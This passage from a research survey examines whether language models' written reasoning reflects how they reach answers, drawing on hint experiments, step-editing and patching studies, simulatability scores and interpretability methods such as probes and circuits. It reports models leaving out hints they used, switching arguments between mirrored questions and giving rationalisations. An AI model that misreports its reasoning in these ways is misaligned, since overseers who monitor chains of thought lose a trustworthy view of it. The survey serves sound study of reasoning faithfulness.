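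A test that measures only whether the final answer changed would count all but the 3 percent as evidence of post hoc reasoning. Kang and colleagues criticise Lanham and colleagues' measure for this reason. A model that finds and fixes a mistake in its working is surely taking that working into account. But the "Wait" might itself be a rationalisation, if the model already had the right total and the altered step did not lead to it.

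To see what happened inside the model, Kang and colleagues focused on the step 511 + 30, where an edit to the text produced the implied result only 21.1 percent of the time. They first patched in the altered number at one layer at a time. When they patched the middle layers, from about the fifth to the nineteenth, the model mostly gave the result that the patch implied. When they patched earlier or later layers, it mostly gave the original result. A late patch fails because the model has already read the number by then. The failure of early patches is more surprising, since more of the network comes after them. The researchers suggest that the early layers check the number against the rest of the text, and that the model relies on it less if something doesn't fit. A patch in the middle layers would arrive after this check.

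Their other experiment tests the idea more directly. A language model uses *attention* to draw information from earlier positions in the text, and its attention pattern records how much it draws from each. If an edit loses its influence because it shifts the model's attention elsewhere, imposing the normal pattern should restore that influence. The researchers recorded attention patterns from 20 other sums without edits and imposed them on runs with an edited step. The model then gave the result implied by the edit 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 14.7 percent in a control that used patterns from sums with an edit. Freezing the attention can't by itself explain the rise, because they froze it in both conditions.

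The written number determines the next one in about three cases out of four when the model's attention is kept as it would be in an ordinary run, but in about one case out of five when the attention can change in response to the edit. An experimenter who only edited the text would report the lower figure and conclude that the model mostly did not use the written step.

The skip-step networks of Wang and colleagues return the value of the prompt x whatever the written step s. Another network could calculate its answer from s when s agrees with x, and from x when it doesn't. This network would use its written step in every ordinary run, but its answer would be the value of x for every possible s. Editing the step therefore can't distinguish it from a network that ignores its steps, which is only possible by examining how the networks compute their answers internally.

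How far this extends beyond sums is unclear. The step 511 + 30 showed the pattern more strongly than most other steps. At the step where the model copies the finished sum, imposing ordinary attention patterns made the edit *less* effective, and the researchers think that borrowed patterns may damage the model's workings. With other prompts, and in a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, most steps followed the edit either nearly always or nearly never. On the lookup problems, Qwen3-4B followed 88 percent of text edits even though each edited step contradicted the prompt, so there was no sign of a problem this large. A model may be more likely to work from the question instead of the written step when it can easily do the step by itself, as with 511 + 30.

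A model may not be able to tell when someone has altered its reasoning. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) altered the first half of models' reasoning in half of its examples and asked them whether they suspected a change. At best, the models did only modestly better than chance, and sometimes they did worse. A shift in attention can keep a bad number from affecting the answer without enabling the model to report the change.

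### Two causes, each enough

Written reasoning may have helped produce an answer even if the answer stays the same without it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a common scoring rule that replaces the entire reasoning with three dots and counts it as unfaithful if the answer doesn't change. This rule can mislead when the answer is *overdetermined*, meaning that more than one computation was enough to produce it. Suppose a model works out a sum from its written steps and also, in parallel, directly from the question. The answer stays the same if the steps are deleted, so by this rule the steps did nothing. But it would also stay the same if we could block only the direct computation, so by the same rule that computation did nothing either. Both conclusions can't be right, because at least one of the two computations produced the answer.

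Alternatively, the direct computation might have no influence unless the steps fail. It would then be what Swain called a pseudo-overdeterminant, something that didn't cause the answer but would have if the actual causes had been missing. The steps would be the only cause of the answer in the ordinary run, but the scoring rule would still count them as unfaithful. In the sums that Kang and colleagues studied, the two computations often seem to be active together. After an edit, the model frequently gave substantial probability to both the original number and the one implied by the edit, so most steps were partly used.

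The clearest sign of overdetermination in their results involves numbers that the chain repeats. The number 511 appears first as the result of 111 + 400 and then at the start of 511 + 30. Changing only the first copy altered the next sum in the expected way 9.4 percent of the time, changing only the second did so 21.1 percent of the time, and changing both did so every time. The same pattern appeared at the end of the chain, where the model writes the total twice before giving it to the user. Changing only the later copy never affected the answer, but changing both did so 99.2 percent of the time.

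A majority vote among three would behave roughly this way, with one vote for each copy and one for the model's own calculation from the question. If all three agree, changing any one vote doesn't change the result, so someone who tested the votes one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues report that a few steps have a strong causal effect on the model's answer and that most are "decorative". *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) also finds that changing a single step rarely has a meaningful effect, but attributes this to redundancy, because the model can recover the answer from the other steps. Tests on single steps can't easily tell a decorative step from a redundant one, and this problem is likely to be common because long chains of thought repeat themselves a great deal.

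Changing several steps together would help, which is why that paper moves on to groups of steps. But a chain of only ten steps has 1,023 possible groups, and the experimenter needs to know which steps belong together. The altered copies of 511 worked because they agreed with each other, which made the model less likely to draw on other parts of the text. The question still contained 111 + 435. Changing it too would remove that last inconsistency, but the model would then be doing a different sum.

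## Are correct reasoning steps more likely to be the steps a model used?

To find out whether a model used its written steps, researchers have to run it many times with alterations, and they often need access to its activations. Checking whether the steps are correct takes only someone who knows the subject. The easier check would help with the harder question if models rarely wrote correct steps that they didn't use. By Bayes' rule, if the steps turn out to be correct, then

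odds that the model used them = odds before checking × (share of used chains that are correct ÷ share of unused chains that are correct).

To estimate the last of these shares, researchers need cases where something other than the written steps determined the answer. The simplest way to create such cases is to give the model the answer.

### Planting a hint

In a hint experiment, a model answers a question, then answers it again with a clue added. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, gives this example: "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A). What do you think?" If the model switches to A, the clue probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. Other clues put the answer in made-up metadata or in code that appears to grade the question.

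The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Turpin's team reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked B when it was wrong. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern.

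Chen and colleagues (2025) put an answer directly in the prompt. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. In another study, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59 percent of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, which lacks R1's training in reasoning, mentioned them only 7 percent of the time.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that these experiments plant one known cue and measure one behaviour chosen in advance. If the written reasoning doesn't mention the cue, that shows only that the reasoning was incomplete. The written steps could still have helped cause the answer if the cue steered the reasoning and the reasoning then produced the answer.

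Any argument for a wrong answer must contain a mistake, so a careful reader might notice it when the hint is wrong. This check can fail when the hint is correct, because the argument may contain no mistakes.

### Correct but incomplete

*Correct but Incomplete* (Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie, 2026) gave six small open models the right answer disguised as a guess by the user. The 450 questions covered school science, school arithmetic and yes-or-no facts. Accuracy rose by 2.6 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model and question type. For each model, the researchers sampled 30 answers that had changed from wrong to right, and Richards read the reasoning given for all 180.

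In 173 of the chains, the model didn't mention the guess, but 87 of those were still valid derivations of the answer. Depending on the model, 90 to 100 percent of chains omitted the guess, and 36 to 59 percent of those were valid.

If we treat all 173 chains as unused, about half of unused chains are correct. Even if every used chain were correct, finding that a chain is correct would then only double the odds that the model used it, for example raising the probability from 1/2 to 2/3. Checking correctness would be even less informative for stronger models, because a model that nearly always writes correct steps will do so whether or not it uses them.

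But the figure of one half is rough. Some of the 173 chains may have helped produce the answer, just as a pupil who sees the answer in the back of the book may then find the right method. The study also did not test an irrelevant addition to the prompt, which might have changed some answers by itself. Without the guess, two of the models got only 10 and 17 percent of the yes-or-no questions right, much worse than chance, so some of their "wrong" answers were probably failures to give a usable answer. Richards and colleagues claim only that correct but incomplete chains exist, and say that no current method can estimate how common they are on ordinary questions.

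### Arguments that change with the question

A model's explanation can also leave out a cause that nobody planted. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, ten times each. In every pair, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", one answer should be yes and the other no.

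Researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly reasoned that the river is in the Northern Hemisphere and the salt flat is in the Southern, and answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that "south of" has no practical meaning for places so far apart, and answered no again. Across 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 99 percent of the time and to the second 63 percent of the time. A model that relied on the hemispheres would have answered yes to the second question, so these results cast doubt on whether the valid argument it gave for the first question led to its answer.

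The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if the model leaned towards yes or no on questions of that kind and was much less accurate on the question whose correct answer went against that leaning. The rate was highest for GPT-4o-mini, at 13.49 percent. It was 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 percent, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

Arcuschin and colleagues consider whether rewording a question changes which facts the model recalls, in which case the reasoning might accurately describe how it reached each answer. In the typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs involved only changed facts, such as two different release dates for the same film. But in another 18 percent, the model kept its facts and switched its argument, which recall can't explain. The researchers could also partly read the model's leaning towards yes or no from its activations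 before the reasoning began. The lowest rates of unfaithfulness are less certain, because an estimated 2 percent of the pairs are still ambiguous, more than enough to account for Claude's two unfaithful pairs.

### What mistakes reveal

We can learn more about how a model reached its answer from its mistakes than from its correct steps. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the longest side of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12. It wrongly writes 16, then uses the correct value, 13, to find the perimeter without mentioning the change. If it had used the 16, its perimeter would have been 33 instead of 30, so the 13 came from somewhere else. If it had written 13 at first, we couldn't have told whether it used that step.

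A gap in an argument can be revealing too. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for illogical steps behind right answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. One problem asks for which n there are positive integers a, b and c such that

2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, stated that n = 1 works. For n = 2 it tried a single set of numbers, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger n. The answer is right, but nothing the model wrote could have established it. When the researchers showed this step to the same model in a new conversation, it called the step invalid. The model can't have remembered the solution, since the exam took place after its training data ended. Perhaps it guessed from the pattern, or worked out more than it wrote.

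Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that chains of thought are more useful for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying correct ones. Their conclusion is about whether to accept an answer, but something similar holds for what caused it. If a model reaches the right answer after an incorrect step, it probably didn't rely on that step alone, but correct steps don't show whether the model used them. An error that carries through to the answer, as it did for the pupil who got 94, is better evidence that a step was used than any number of correct steps.

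### Resemblance and causal effect

An ideal study would score a large set of chains for both correctness and use, and check whether the scores rise together. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares use with how closely a model's internal state after reasoning resembles its state when it answers immediately.

Five models answered each question both ways. The researchers then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks an activation down into features, to list how strongly each feature was active as the model gave its answer. Let d be this list for the direct answer and c the list for the answer after reasoning. One measure is their similarity,

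overlap = (d · c) / (|d| |c|),

which is 1 if the same features are active in the same proportions and 0 if the lists have no active features in common. The other measure is causal. The researchers removed the shared features from the direct run and recorded how far the probability of the answer fell:

Δp = P(answer) − P(answer without the shared features).

The researchers sorted the examples into high and low halves by overlap and again by causal effect, then checked whether the halves matched. For Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, the correlations on four sets of questions were 0.04, 0.04, 0.07 and 0.12. The highest was for school arithmetic, where 56 percent of the examples with high overlap also had a high causal effect, compared with 44 percent of those with low overlap. Across all five models, the correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.18.

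So the amount of overlap barely predicts how much the shared features matter to the answer. They mattered as a group, since removing them lowered the answer's probability much more than removing the same number of other features. But overlap was high for most examples, which left little variation to compare with the causal effect. The study also included only questions that a model answered the same way with and without reasoning, where it had the least need to reason.

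These correlations concern resemblance rather than correctness, so they don't answer our question directly. Some of the study's examples are more relevant. When asked which characteristics people are not born with, Gemma-2-2B wrote that people learn skills through experience and that genetics determines height. Both statements are true and support the answer "skills", but the model chose "height". On another question, it dismissed every option as irrelevant and then picked the right one.

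### Training on the wrong steps

Another way to separate whether steps are correct from whether a model uses them is to change the steps it learns to write. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University did this in *Beyond Semantics* (2025) with formal planning tasks, such as finding a route through a maze. In these tasks, a program can check the steps and the solution separately.

Quanta Magazine reports that the group's models did no worse at the task when trained on incorrect or irrelevant steps than when trained on correct ones. It also reports that models trained only on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid ones but still reached the right solution.

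The first result shows that a model can learn to solve these problems without learning to write correct steps. It doesn't show that a model trained on correct steps ignores them, because the two models may have learned different methods, as Wang, Alazali and Zhong's toy arithmetic networks did. The second result is stronger evidence, because a model can't have reached a correct solution just by following an invalid derivation.

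A model might also depend on the words it writes but not on their meaning. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes the reasoning *text*, which a person reads as English, from the reasoning *tokens*, the same symbols viewed as a means of carrying information from one round of the model's computation to the next. Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. Kambhampati compares a model's chain of thought to a person mumbling to jog their memory, where the words hardly matter. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from Kambhampati's group, objects to treating such text as a record of thinking.

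That doesn't fit the results on Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's lookup problems, where the larger model's answers usually depended on the content of its steps. If it were true in general, a reader's judgement that the steps are correct would be no evidence of whether the model used them.

### When a model needs its steps

The clues in most hint experiments are so simple that a model doesn't need to write about them. METR objects that this makes chains of thought look less informative than they are. It suggests treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad, which should be most informative when the model can't do the task without it.

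METR gave three models mathematics problems that they had failed ten times out of ten, each with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers instead of multiple-choice options, to rule out lucky guesses. The 131 clues ranged from trivial to fairly elaborate. In one, an email describes a donkey that bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and leaves 8, and a reply says to add 4 to the original length, which gives 15. METR classed a clue as requiring a chain of thought if the model gave the right answer a probability of 1 percent or less when it had to respond immediately.

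It then applied two standards. Under *strict* faithfulness, the model has to acknowledge that it used the clue. *Relaxed* faithfulness also accepts a response that shows every major step from the clue to the answer. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". A model that says it dreamed that it should multiply 8 by 2, and then adds 7, meets the relaxed standard but not the strict one.

The models were not reliably faithful by the strict standard, even with complex clues. By the relaxed standard, METR found only three plausible failures in 21,272 runs where the clue required a chain of thought. These results suggest that whether a model needs a reasoning step predicts whether it used that step much better than whether the step is correct. They also help explain the omissions that Richards and colleagues found, since a model doesn't need to work anything out to use a user's guess at the answer.

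But in the dream example, the relaxed standard accepts an explanation that describes the calculation truthfully and gives a false source for the numbers. The source matters a great deal to anyone asking whether the model solved the problem. The models also often ignored the clues, so METR wrote a rather unnatural prompt to make them use the clues more reliably. METR acknowledges that the prompt may also have made them mention the clues more often.

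METR tested whether a reader could tell that a model had used a clue by giving another model the problem and the reasoning, but not the clue. This detector caught 99.3 percent of the runs that used a clue, and nearly as many when the clue was trivial. It wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of the runs that didn't use one. Even at these rates, if one run in a hundred used a clue, only 21 percent of the flagged runs would have used one.

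### Predicting the next answer

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) offer a different defence of models' explanations, one that sets aside what happens inside the model. They start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on similar inputs.

For example, a model reads a patient's details, says whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees the details and the answer, and predicts what the first model will say about another patient who differs in at most two respects. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), which uses the same measure, instructs its predictor to work out what the other AI would answer, even if it disagrees. The score is called *Normalized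 Simulatability Gain*:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 80 to 86 percent, they remove 6 of its 20 percentage points of error, so the NSG is 0.3. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they made the predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, and averaged the results over five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with NSGs between 11.0 and 36.5 percent. The average NSG was highest for diabetes, at 42.8 percent, and lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6.0 percent.

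However, between about 5 and 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and making it swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it made the car swerve into the men. The principle is reasonable and supports the first choice, but it can't have determined both choices.

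Earlier work was less encouraging. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) describes a study in which people found models' explanations very convincing, but how convincing they were did not correlate with how well they helped people predict the models' behavior. It also warns that people may ignore the explanation and predict from their own knowledge. Comparing prediction accuracy with and without the explanation largely solves this problem. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, make this comparison with both human users and models, and treat the result as a measure of how useful an explanation is.

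Usefulness for prediction is a weaker property than causal faithfulness, as one of Mayne and colleagues' experiments shows. They replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The original explanations scored higher in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. The GPT-5 models, for example, scored 35.9 percent with their own explanations and 31.7 percent with the replacements.

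The researchers take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. That may be right, but the substitute explanations, written without access to the process they explained, kept between 88 and 95 percent of the benefit. They could have helped because different models judge such cases in similar ways, or because any sensible explanation shows the predictor what to pay attention to. Most of an explanation's predictive value therefore doesn't depend on the model reporting its own workings.

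The choice of test cases matters too. Suppose a model estimates people's incomes from their occupations, but its explanation is that it uses their education. If the next person differs in both, the false explanation may predict the answer as well as the true one would. A test case can distinguish the two explanations only if it changes either occupation or education, but not both. The measure is also undefined for the sum 36 + 59, because an observer who can add already predicts a reliable model's answers perfectly, which makes the formula zero divided by zero.

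A wrong prediction doesn't prove that an explanation was false. A model may use its stated reason in one case and a different reason in the next, or it may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Mayne and colleagues estimate that for Qwen3-32B, such inconsistency would limit even an ideal predictor to an NSG of 77.8 percent. The actual NSG was 35.6 percent, so most of the shortfall from 100 percent has some other cause.

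### What both sides accept

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer unless someone verifies it by other means. They set four conditions for a faithful chain. Its steps must make a difference to the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning, the reasoning must disclose every critical cause, and it must be sound. Soundness is a separate matter from whether the model used the reasoning. Barez and colleagues say soundness isn't strictly required, because a model can reason badly, yet they also call all four conditions jointly necessary, which would rule out a pupil's honest account of reaching 94 by unsound reasoning.

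They also had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers about chains of thought from 2024 and 2025. By its count, 21.7 percent had methods or safety arguments that depended on the chain accurately describing the model's computation. Among papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did.

Their critics concede a good deal. METR sees little hope for strict faithfulness and warns against taking chains of thought at face value. Mayne and colleagues accept that examples of unfaithful explanations are widespread, and that an average score may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. Barez and colleagues also make concessions. They accept that chains of thought are useful for communication and monitoring, and that on hard tasks the written steps can be part of the computation that produces the answer, which they recommend judging task by task.

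They may even concede too much about the carried 1. They class Claude's explanation of its sum as "lossy, not false", meaning incomplete. But the trace showed no carrying step, so unless it missed one, the explanation was false.

Barez and colleagues argue that it is fair to expect more of a model than of a person, even though people rationalise too. We can check human testimony in important matters against documents and other evidence, and we can inspect a model's activations in a way that we can't inspect a person's thoughts. They also discuss a model that copies a correct diagnosis from similar cases in its training data, then explains it with textbook medicine. They grant that the explanation is useful because it helps a doctor verify the diagnosis. But it gives the doctor no warning that the model could misdiagnose a later patient who resembles the old cases but has a different disease.

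## When does an explanation of a neural network describe its workings and not only fit its outputs?

A doctor who reads a model's textbook explanation has only the model's account of its diagnosis. Researchers can also construct explanations themselves by studying how a network's outputs vary with its inputs or by examining its activations. Like the model's explanation, these may fit every answer that anyone checks and still describe a process the network doesn't use.

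### A rule that fits nearby cases

A *surrogate model* is a simple rule that imitates a complicated network. LIME, a method that Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, makes many altered copies of one input, records the network's output for each, and fits a simple rule to the results. It gives more weight to copies close to the original, because the rule only has to hold for similar inputs.

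Suppose a network scores loan applicants by squaring their savings, in thousands of pounds, and dividing by 10. It ignores income. Ann earns £40,000 and has saved £20,000, and among applicants like her, savings happen to be half of income. Someone who doesn't know how the network works could fit the rule "double the income in thousands and subtract 40" to its scores.

| Income (£ thousands) | Savings (£ thousands) | Network's score | Rule's score |
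|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 19 | 36.1 | 36 |
| 40 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 42 | 21 | 44.1 | 44 |
| 44 | 20 | 40 | 48 |

The rule is off by at most 0.1 for the applicants who fit the pattern, but by 8 for the last applicant, who earns more than Ann but has saved no more than she has. If Ann took the rule as advice and got a raise, her score wouldn't change.

LIME can avoid this error if its copies vary income and savings separately. But many of the copies would then describe unusual applicants, whose scores may be a poor guide to how the network treats real applicants. Keeping the copies realistic would preserve the correlation between income and savings that caused the error.

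Even a rule that names the right feature describes only how the output depends on the input. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) classes LIME as a behavioural method because it treats the network as an input that causes an output, with nothing in between. At that level, the method of carrying the 1 is indistinguishable from the method Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59, because both give the same answer.

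### Maps that survive random weights

A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, that supposedly mattered most to the output. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several kinds of map by replacing networks' trained weights with random ones. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so a map that shows how the trained network recognises one ought to change completely. Some maps barely changed. A map that mostly traces the outlines of objects would barely change, because the outlines are in the photograph whatever the network does.

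Passing this test shows only that a map depends on the weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper about false findings in this field, lists further problems found in later work. One group altered images in ways that changed the map arbitrarily but kept the network's output the same. Another found that small changes to an input make maps unstable. A 2024 proof showed that no method of this type can meet a set of intuitive requirements across broad classes of models.

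### Information that is present and information that is used

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about parts of speech. But much of the probe's success may come from what it learned in its own training, and the network may never use the information.

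John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* in 2019 to test whether a probe's success comes from the probe itself. They give every word an arbitrary label, so that "cat" might always be a 3, and train the same probe to predict the labels. Nothing in the network's training would lead it to represent these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must be powerful enough to memorise them. Its success with parts of speech is then weaker evidence that the network represents parts of speech.

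An experimenter can test whether the network uses the information by removing it. In *amnesic probing*, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, the experimenter erases from the activations whatever allowed the probe to succeed and checks whether the network's behaviour changes. If it does, the network probably relied on the erased information. If it doesn't, the network may not have used the information, or another part of the network may have compensated for the loss. Dalton's attempts to swap the carry in Olmo-3 mostly failed, which leaves a similar doubt.

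### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, which is also how Rubin's researcher with 20 false hypotheses gets a publishable result.

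*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls any analysis a "dead salmon" if it finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its simplest example uses BERT, a language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. When this network was given 300 sentences from film reviews, some patterns in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations.

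The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because it really can predict the reviews' sentiment. The mistake lies in comparing it with random guessing when the question is what the network learned. The paper therefore trains probes on the real BERT and on 100 copies with random weights, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (100 + 1).

The smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the real BERT easily beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. A word like "awful" indicates the sentiment by itself, and that information may still be there after the word passes through random layers.

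For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. The paper also repeats a well-known experiment in which probes recover the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations for their names. In the small model Pythia-160M, a probe could explain about 45 percent of the variation before the names passed through any of the model's main layers. Random layers reduced this to about 38 percent. Trained layers did slightly better than random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the last layers. The model had therefore learned something about geography beyond what was in the names' initial representations.

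BERT may still use sentiment, and its layers do contain information about it. The comparison shows that a successful probe is weak evidence that the trained layers computed the sentiment.

### Swapping one step of an algorithm

Activation patching can provide evidence that a network uses a piece of information, and researchers have extended it well beyond single examples. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) traces this work from a 2020 study of gender bias in a language model's layers to a 2023 study that made it practical to search large models for an algorithm's variables.

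A successful patch shows that some activation matters. *Causal abstraction* tests a more ambitious claim, that the network carries out a particular algorithm, by matching the algorithm's intermediate values to parts of the network. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a puzzle about four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The answer is "true" if the first two shapes match and so do the last two, or if neither pair matches. An obvious algorithm computes

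- Y₁: do the first two shapes match?
- Y₂: do the last two match?
- the answer: are Y₁ and Y₂ the same?

Suppose we think that certain neurons hold Y₁. We give the network a *base* input, triangle, triangle, triangle, square, for which Y₁ is true, Y₂ is false and the answer is "false". We also give it a *source* input, square, triangle, triangle, triangle, for which Y₁ is false, Y₂ is true and the answer is also "false". Then we perform an *interchange intervention* by rerunning the base input with the chosen neurons set to the values they had on the source input. In the algorithm, this makes Y₁ false while Y₂ stays false, so the answer should become "true". Both inputs normally give "false", so copying the source's answer into the base run wouldn't produce this result.

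*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps that come out as the algorithm predicts:

IIA = swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer ÷ swaps tried.

There are 3⁴ = 81 possible inputs, so there are 81² = 6,561 pairs of base and source inputs for Y₁. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to carry out the algorithm, and the network passes the test for every pair.

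A score has to be well above what irrelevant neurons would achieve. Suppose the network solves the puzzle but the chosen neurons have no effect, so the network always gives its answer for the base input. The algorithm still predicts this answer whenever Y₁ is the same for both inputs. Two random shapes match a third of the time, so Y₁ is the same with probability (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 5/9, and the irrelevant neurons score about 56 percent.

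Interchange interventions can distinguish between algorithms that give the same outputs. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained the language model GPT-2 small to judge statements of the form "(p and q) or r". This is logically equivalent to "(p or r) and (q or r)", so a model using either formula would give the same answers. The researchers found a place in the network where swapping activations between inputs had almost exactly the effect of swapping the value of "p and q". They concluded that the model had learned the first formula.

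### When the map does the computing

In a trained network, a value such as Y₁ rarely has its own neurons. Researchers therefore look for a map that converts the activations into new coordinates, some of which hold the value. They swap those coordinates and convert back. The map is usually linear, in effect a rotation, and researchers use a computer to search for one that makes the swaps produce the results the algorithm predicts.

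In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then under certain assumptions some map will match *any* algorithm for a task to *any* network that solves it. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps all the information about the input and that its activations can still lead to every possible output.

The researchers also tried this with networks that can't do the task. In their example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm finds the repeated name and answers with the other. With a flexible map, language models with random weights reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 percent. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only around step 3,000 of training, but the researchers' most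 flexible map scored almost perfectly at every stage they tested. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained.

A random network preserves enough information about the sentence for a flexible map to do the remaining computation. Powerful probes already had this problem, and intervening on the network didn't solve it. The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, and that map may fit particular inputs so closely that it would be useless on others. The experiments are more troubling, because the researchers scored the maps on examples they hadn't used to find them.

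*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses only linear maps because success with a non-linear map is weaker evidence for an explanation. This is sensible, but it assumes that networks store the relevant information linearly, and there is evidence that they sometimes don't. Researchers may therefore miss a real mechanism if they allow only linear maps, but they can find mechanisms that aren't there if they allow any map. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide which maps to allow.

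### Eighty-five circuits for one function

A *circuit* is a part of a network that reproduces some behaviour of the whole. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests identify only one circuit and only one interpretation of it. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network might compute this by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or by checking separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first".

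The network was small enough for the researchers to test every circuit on its own, and 85 gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical step, such as "and" or "or", consistent with its activations. They found about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two algorithms and searched for places in the network that matched their steps. They found 159 matches with a perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

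As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

These numbers partly reflect how easy the test is. "Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, so a circuit can pass by getting four cases right, allowing for some noise. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. They also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, even though a network with a backup copy would contain the algorithm in both places. They acknowledge that large language models may differ from their toy networks, but reasonably ask for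 evidence that the problem disappears in larger networks.

There are signs that a circuit can fit a network's outputs without describing how the network works. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that the circuit that researchers find can change substantially when they use different but equivalent examples of the same concept. It also cites work in which rewording the prompts substantially changed the circuit found in a language model.

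*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reduces the problem to a network with one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If we switch off B by setting it to 0, A still gives the right output, and B does too if we switch off A. So A alone, B alone and the two together all count as circuits. If we prefer the smallest circuit, we are left with A alone or B alone, each of which omits half of what the network did.

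The answer is overdetermined, like the sums in which the number 511 appeared twice. But an interchange intervention can show which explanation is correct. When X is 0, we set A to 1, the value it would have had if X were 1. The network now outputs 1. The circuit containing only B predicts 0, because A isn't part of it. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, which leaves the explanation that both nodes contribute.

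Knowing where to intervene helped us. In a large network, the backup routes may operate only in some contexts, and finding them is most of the difficulty. *PLOT* (2026) notes that a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) supports a proposed match only for the pairs of inputs tested. An incompatible explanation can also score just as well.

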